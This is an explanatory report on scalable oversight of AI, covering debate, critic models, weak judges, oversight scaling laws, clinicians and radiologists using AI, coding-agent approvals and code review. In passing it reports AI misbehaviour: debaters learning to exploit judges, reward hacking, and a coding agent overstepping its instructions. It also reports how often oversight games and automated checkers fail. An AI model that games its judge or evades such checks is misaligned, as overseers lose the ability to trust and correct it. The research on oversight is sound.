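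Newer critics find many errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers, and the best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71.6 percent of them. All the models together found 83.3 percent, because some caught errors that others missed. An overseer could therefore catch more errors by using several different critics, but would have more complaints to sort through.

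Someone still has to decide which criticisms are correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews, some written by AI, of published papers. One scientist, who noted a lack of expertise in the method, marked three AI criticisms of the same paper as correct because each one "seems reasonable". This is the same problem as in the drug-dose example, except that the person is judging a critique instead of an answer.

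### Weaker models as judges

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. They can then also vary the judge's strength while keeping the questions and debaters the same, which is close to the missing experiment on task difficulty.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions with four AI judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Compared with judges answering unaided, debate helped every judge except the weakest on questions about a text the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, science and logic questions with no hidden text, it helped a little or not at all, and it made the strongest judge worse. This supports the suspicion that hiding a text from a judge is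 a poor way to simulate a lack of skill.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it chooses. This is closer to how people use AI. The judges usually agreed with the consultant whether or not it was right. In open debate, where an opponent argues against the AI's chosen answer, judges caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its right answers.

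Debate therefore helped most when the AI was wrong, which may not raise overall accuracy. In the tests without images or a hidden text, the AI chose the right answer 84 percent of the time. If a judge in open consultancy accepted 95 percent of the AI's right answers and corrected 15 percent of its wrong ones, the judge would be right 82 percent of the time. If debate changed those figures to 85 and 50 percent, the judge's accuracy would fall to 79 percent, even though the judge would correct over three times as many errors. Debate might still be better for training, since an AI that wins approval for wrong answers learns to repeat them.

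Judges can be easy to sway even without a skilled opponent. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judged answers to questions involving images. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the models' rejection rate by about 13 percentage points on average, and explanations written to persuade were no more effective than ordinary ones. Models accepted answers they had called definitely incorrect 36 to 39 percent of the time once an explanation was added, compared with 10 percent when the explanation had no real content.

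The best protocol may depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judge scored 6.3 points higher than with debate, while two stronger judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreement than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. The danger is that the advisers agree on something false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

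Most of these experiments only prompt models to debate, although the theory is about models trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate training. One model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the proposer replies, and a judge model decides. Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to exploit flaws in the scoring than ordinary training on AI feedback does. They also cite training experiments in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

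### What model judges reveal about people

Model judges can show whether a transcript contains enough information to identify the right answer, and how the transcript's usefulness changes with the judge's ability. They are much worse evidence of how readily people defer, because a person may accept an answer when she is tired, short of time or unwilling to check it, and a model doesn't face the same pressures.

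Models also know different things than people do. In Carro and colleagues' study, most of the commercial models answered around 85 percent or more of the obscure questions correctly before any debate and without induced beliefs, while people were near chance. Debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be random variation. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. If the researchers had tested only models, they might have concluded that debate doesn't help people with such questions.

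Human judges do better than model judges in some studies and worse in others. Khan and colleagues' human judges beat their model judges by 12 points after debates. Rahman and colleagues' model judges, when told to adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people, scored 78.5 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for real people. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models may have little training in judging debates, because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. They also consider it an open question whether people will be able to follow the arguments of AI systems far more capable than themselves.

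### Fitting a curve to the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight gets worse as the overseen model pulls ahead. They had many pairs of models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They then gave every model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_o$ and the opponent's is $E_m$, the overseer's chance of winning is

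$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_m - E_o)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50 percent, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. The researchers related them to each model's general ability, $g$, which they took from a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots. Their proposed curve has a flat part, a slope and another flat part:

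$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play the game properly, so a bit more general ability doesn't help. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. Above $g_2$, the model has mastered the game. All three parts of this curve appeared in a simple counting game, but in the oversight games the researchers mostly worked with the sloping middle part.

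The slope determines how much a gap in general ability affects the chance of winning. Suppose an overseer and an opponent are evenly matched, and the opponent then gains 400 points of general ability. If the opponent's slope is 1, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 9 percent. With a slope of 0.25, it falls to 36 percent, and with a slope of zero it doesn't change.

In the debate game, the judge's skill rose with general ability while the debaters' skill stayed about flat, presumably because each debater faced an equally able opponent. When models inspected code for planted flaws, the opponent's skill rose faster with general ability than the overseer's did.

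Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 general points. They allowed for chains in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They chose the best number of steps. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of two steps that each work 80 percent of the time works 64 percent of the time.

| Oversight game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
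|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden opponent in a group (the party game Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Finding a planted flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. At this gap, the estimate for debate is barely better than chance. All four figures assume that the fitted lines continue and that skill never levels off. The gap is measured in chatbot ratings, so it can't be converted directly into the difference in accuracy between a person and an AI.

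### Dividing the work among specialists

Debate and critics are meant to make a hard question easier for one judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead proposes asking each expert only about their own field. For example, a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, that identifies the right answer. If the specialist says no, that rules out one wrong answer, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

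An AI that is right never chooses the ruled-out answer. An AI that is wrong has chosen one of three wrong answers, so it hits the ruled-out one a third of the time. Each hit therefore stands for three errors. If the AI avoids the ruled-out answer on 90 of 100 questions, it has hit it on 10, which suggests about 30 errors and an accuracy of 70 percent. For $K$ options and an avoidance rate of $q$, the estimate is

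$$\text{accuracy} = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

With $K = 4$ and $q = 0.9$, this is 2.7 − 2, or 0.7. The estimate is unbiased (right on average over repeated samples), and no specialist had to know the full answer to any of those 100 questions.

Each ruling carries less information than a known answer, so researchers need $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many rulings as known answers to get an equally precise estimate, where $A$ is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many for a task with 16 options on which the AI is right 20 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues reduce the number of rulings needed by combining them with whatever full answers the specialists provide.

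The test of the method used rulings generated from questions with known answers, not rulings from real specialists. On a set of medical exam questions, 300 rulings gave an average estimate of 92.7 percent, the same as the AI's accuracy on the full set. Real specialists would sometimes be wrong, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. In the four-option example, the estimate would drop from 70 to 61 percent if 5 percent of the rulings excluded the right answer. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options that match the specialists' fields.

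An overseer could use an estimate of this kind to learn how often the AI is right on questions that no single person can answer, though not to identify which of its answers are wrong. She needs that rate as a baseline for deciding whether to overrule the AI at all.

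## What is seen when professionals and users oversee AI at work

People who oversee AI at work often know the subject well, are short of time, and may harm someone if they make a mistake. Few laboratory experiments have all of these features. But nobody assigns easy and hard cases at random in a hospital or a software company, and the right answer is often unknown. If a doctor rejects an AI's diagnosis, the record seldom shows whether the diagnosis was correct. Randomized trials with professionals partly solve these problems by using cases with agreed answers, though usually no real patient or client is affected.

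### A trial with radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated how likely it was and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Five specialists also judged every case, and the researchers used their average judgment as the correct answer.

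The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3 percent, but it didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4.0 percent.

The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped when the radiologists were unsure, and did harm when they were confident that an abnormality was absent. This second pattern may be partly an artefact, because the researchers sorted cases by the radiologists' unaided estimates, and someone who is unusually sure on one reading will tend to be less sure on another, with or without AI.

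Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explained the results. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an abnormality, then notices a shadow that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, so its estimate should not change hers. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 94 percent. If she discounts the AI and only doubles the odds, she reaches 89 percent, which is still too high even though she gave the AI less weight than her own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues show that AI advice would always help radiologists whose only mistake was to underweight it, but can harm those who also count the same evidence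 twice.

Distrust doesn't seem to explain the underweighting. The radiologists had seen figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output, and only 16 percent called it inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* found the same underweighting among its participants, who judged people's ages from photographs.

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol also argued for separate roles for radiologists and AI in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

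### How much experience protects against wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experienced radiologists are harder to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment along with other research on doctors who use AI. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after seeing a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

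| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms. All three groups also gave a wrong rating about one time in five when the suggestion was right. If these rates held across the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 percent correctly and the very experienced about 71 percent, while accepting every suggestion would have given 70 percent.

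The two columns cover different mammograms, so some of the drop could come from harder cases. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by comparing readings of the same brain scans with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. That count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The groups were tiny, but experience seems to help readers resist the AI's false marks.

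An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers in which the AI missed some cancers. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they used the AI.

Screening can still benefit if the AI makes few such errors. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). Sánchez suggests that AI helps with such tasks partly because a doctor can quickly check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a diagnosis, however, may take much the same reasoning as reaching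 one.

### Trials of doctors with language models

The best-known trial of doctors using a language model fits this suggestion. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six complex written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how the researchers randomly chose which doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to the usual reference sources. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

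The doctors' small gain from using GPT-4 looks like under-reliance on hard cases, but the trial didn't measure its cause. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. They may also have asked GPT-4 poor questions and never received the answers it gave when working alone, in which case they had no chance to dismiss those answers.

The 2025 trial *From Tool to Teammate* made sure clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent with the usual resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not reliably better than the clinicians who worked with it. The two trials used different AI systems, so they don't prove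 that the summaries made the difference, but doctors can evidently benefit from a model that is better than they are at diagnosis.

The form of the advice matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who got AI advice on radiology cases did better overall than those who didn't. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but either difference could be due to chance, so the overall gain depended on how the advice was explained.

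Doctors also use good advice when cases are very hard for them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone and then with a model's suggestions. Working alone, doctors who did not specialize in blood diseases scored well below those who did. Scores rose after the doctors saw the suggestions, and the groups no longer differed reliably.

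Specialists often gain less from AI support, but this doesn't always mean that they dismiss good advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct decisions about stroke treatment from 67 to 83 percent among junior specialists and from 60 to 85 percent among non-specialists. Expert specialists showed no reliable gain, but they had less room to improve. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists are better evidence of under-reliance, since most were less accurate than the AI. The dermatology participants in Liu's data are also better evidence, since they corrected only 10 percent of their wrong first answers when the AI was right.

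Doctors can over-rely on language models too. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI.

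### What hospital records show

Hospital records cover far more cases than these trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists and 117,063 lung scans as one hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97 percent of the time when it found no clot and 84 percent of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30 percent of its flags in the first year but only 12 percent by the second.

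Those figures can't show whether the radiologists were learning when to trust the AI or just becoming less careful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot, and the AI detects 88 percent of clots and clears 86 percent of healthy scans, the average rates from earlier research on such systems. It would flag 88 real clots and 126 false ones, so a perfect radiologist would reject 59 percent of its flags. It would clear 786 scans, 774 of them correctly, so she would accept more than 98 percent of those results. Radiologists therefore have good reason to question the AI more when it flags a clot. Rejecting 12 percent of flags would be far too low for an AI like this one, but it could be right for a more accurate system.

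Patient outcomes don't settle the question either. Death rates stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the AI, but they are a coarse measure of how well radiologists read scans. Only 3.8 percent of patients had a second scan within 30 days, and a clot can dissolve with treatment in that time.

Some of the radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none, with no clear link to experience. Those who inspected 26 percent of the AI's alerts, by moving their cursor over them, agreed with its flags 91 percent of the time. Those who inspected 8 percent and those who inspected 45 percent each agreed 81 percent of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who inspected the fewest alerts bypassed the AI, while those who inspected the most scrutinized it. The same rate of disagreement can therefore come from different kinds of oversight.

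Using AI may also weaken the skills an overseer needs. Sánchez reports that 19 doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of the bowel examinations they did without AI before their centres adopted it, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it in the three months afterwards. Differences in patients or season could explain the drop, since nobody assigned AI at random. If AI caused the drop, relying on it widens the competence gap.

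### The consultants' trial of 2023

Outside medicine, an early trial showed that the same tool can both help and harm skilled workers. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing an idea for a new shoe, consultants who used it worked about 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 40 percent higher.

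The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews to advise a company. About 84 percent of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it. Most consultants could do the task without AI, so a lack of competence can't explain all the failures among those who used it.

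The trial is out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because current models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023. But users still need to know which tasks a model does badly, and some of those tasks may look ordinary to them.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Usage records from coding agents show how people oversee AI across many small decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and agents its customers built on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. New users let it run without approving anything in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

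Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an agent that runs freely may do more in each turn, which gives the user more reasons to interrupt. Interrupting more often also doesn't prove that users catch more errors, since only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

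Among the customers' agents, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Oversight may weaken as tasks get harder, but complex tasks also involve more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each one, and they may attract more experienced users. In Claude Code, people interrupted more often as tasks got more complex. The agent also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

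Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and warned that people stop paying close attention after many requests. A high approval rate alone doesn't show inattention, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect overseer still approves 99.9 percent of them. Users did reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, though people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have found a mistake.

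To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The commands didn't get harder to judge, so fatigue or habit explains the decline better than a lack of knowledge does.

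Anthropic's automated checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People caught only 6 that it allowed. Anthropic was arguing for using auto mode by default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, the checker missed 17 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

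### When code arrives faster than people can review it

At software companies, another programmer usually reviews a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this check by following 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

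Pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. Over the study, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise.

The revert rate can stay stable while review gets much worse, because the number of mistakes that get through depends on both how many the author makes and what share reviewers miss. If 10 percent of changes contain a serious mistake and reviewers miss a fifth of them, 2 percent of changes go through with a serious mistake. If better tools cut the 10 percent to 4 but reviewers now miss half, the result is still 2 percent.

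Someone also has to notice a mistake before they can reverse it, and people may notice mistakes less often when fewer of them read the code. Developers who do notice one may write a fix instead of undoing the change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, though they can't tell whether the extra fixes were for new mistakes or old ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But security flaws and code that is hard to maintain can take much longer to cause trouble.

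The drop in human review seems to have come more from workload than from special trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were as likely as others to receive human review. They also received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to approval.

Other records suggest the problem extends beyond this company. In data from 224 organizations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes 8.1 percentage points less often than other changes. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 percent for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes that a person made with AI closed without an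 explicit review. Such changes got faster approval and less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little responsibility for the existing code than when they came from core members. None of these records sorts changes by how hard they were to check, so they can't show whether reviewers skipped the ones that most needed attention.

### When a computer can check the answer

A computer can check some answers that are far harder to produce than any of this code. Suppose an AI writes a 10-million-line proof of a difficult theorem. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to finish it.

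Nobody has to read a whole proof if it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An overseer can therefore rely on the steps without being able to follow them, even if almost no one could have found the proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and bears on how prime numbers are distributed, shows how this could go wrong. In ordinary notation, it is

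$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, $s$ is a complex number and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is its real part. A mistake in defining $\zeta$ could make this statement trivial. The sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \cdots$ gives the function's value when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but the function is never zero there. If someone wrote a statement that covered only those values, it would be true simply because there were no zeros to consider. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and the proof would be valid, but it would show nothing about the real hypothesis.

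Reviewers also need to confirm that a proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which a computer can list, and that the checking software works. This takes expertise, but much less than finding the proof, and the reviewers read a short statement and its definitions instead of 10 million lines.

Most tasks have no such checker because nobody can state exactly what makes an answer right, or reduce the evidence to steps a computer can verify. For example, whether a dose is safe for a patient depends on clinical trials, blood tests and judgment, and "safe" has no formal definition. Software comes closer, since programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification. But someone has to write the specification, and if they leave out a requirement, a program can meet the specification and still do harm.
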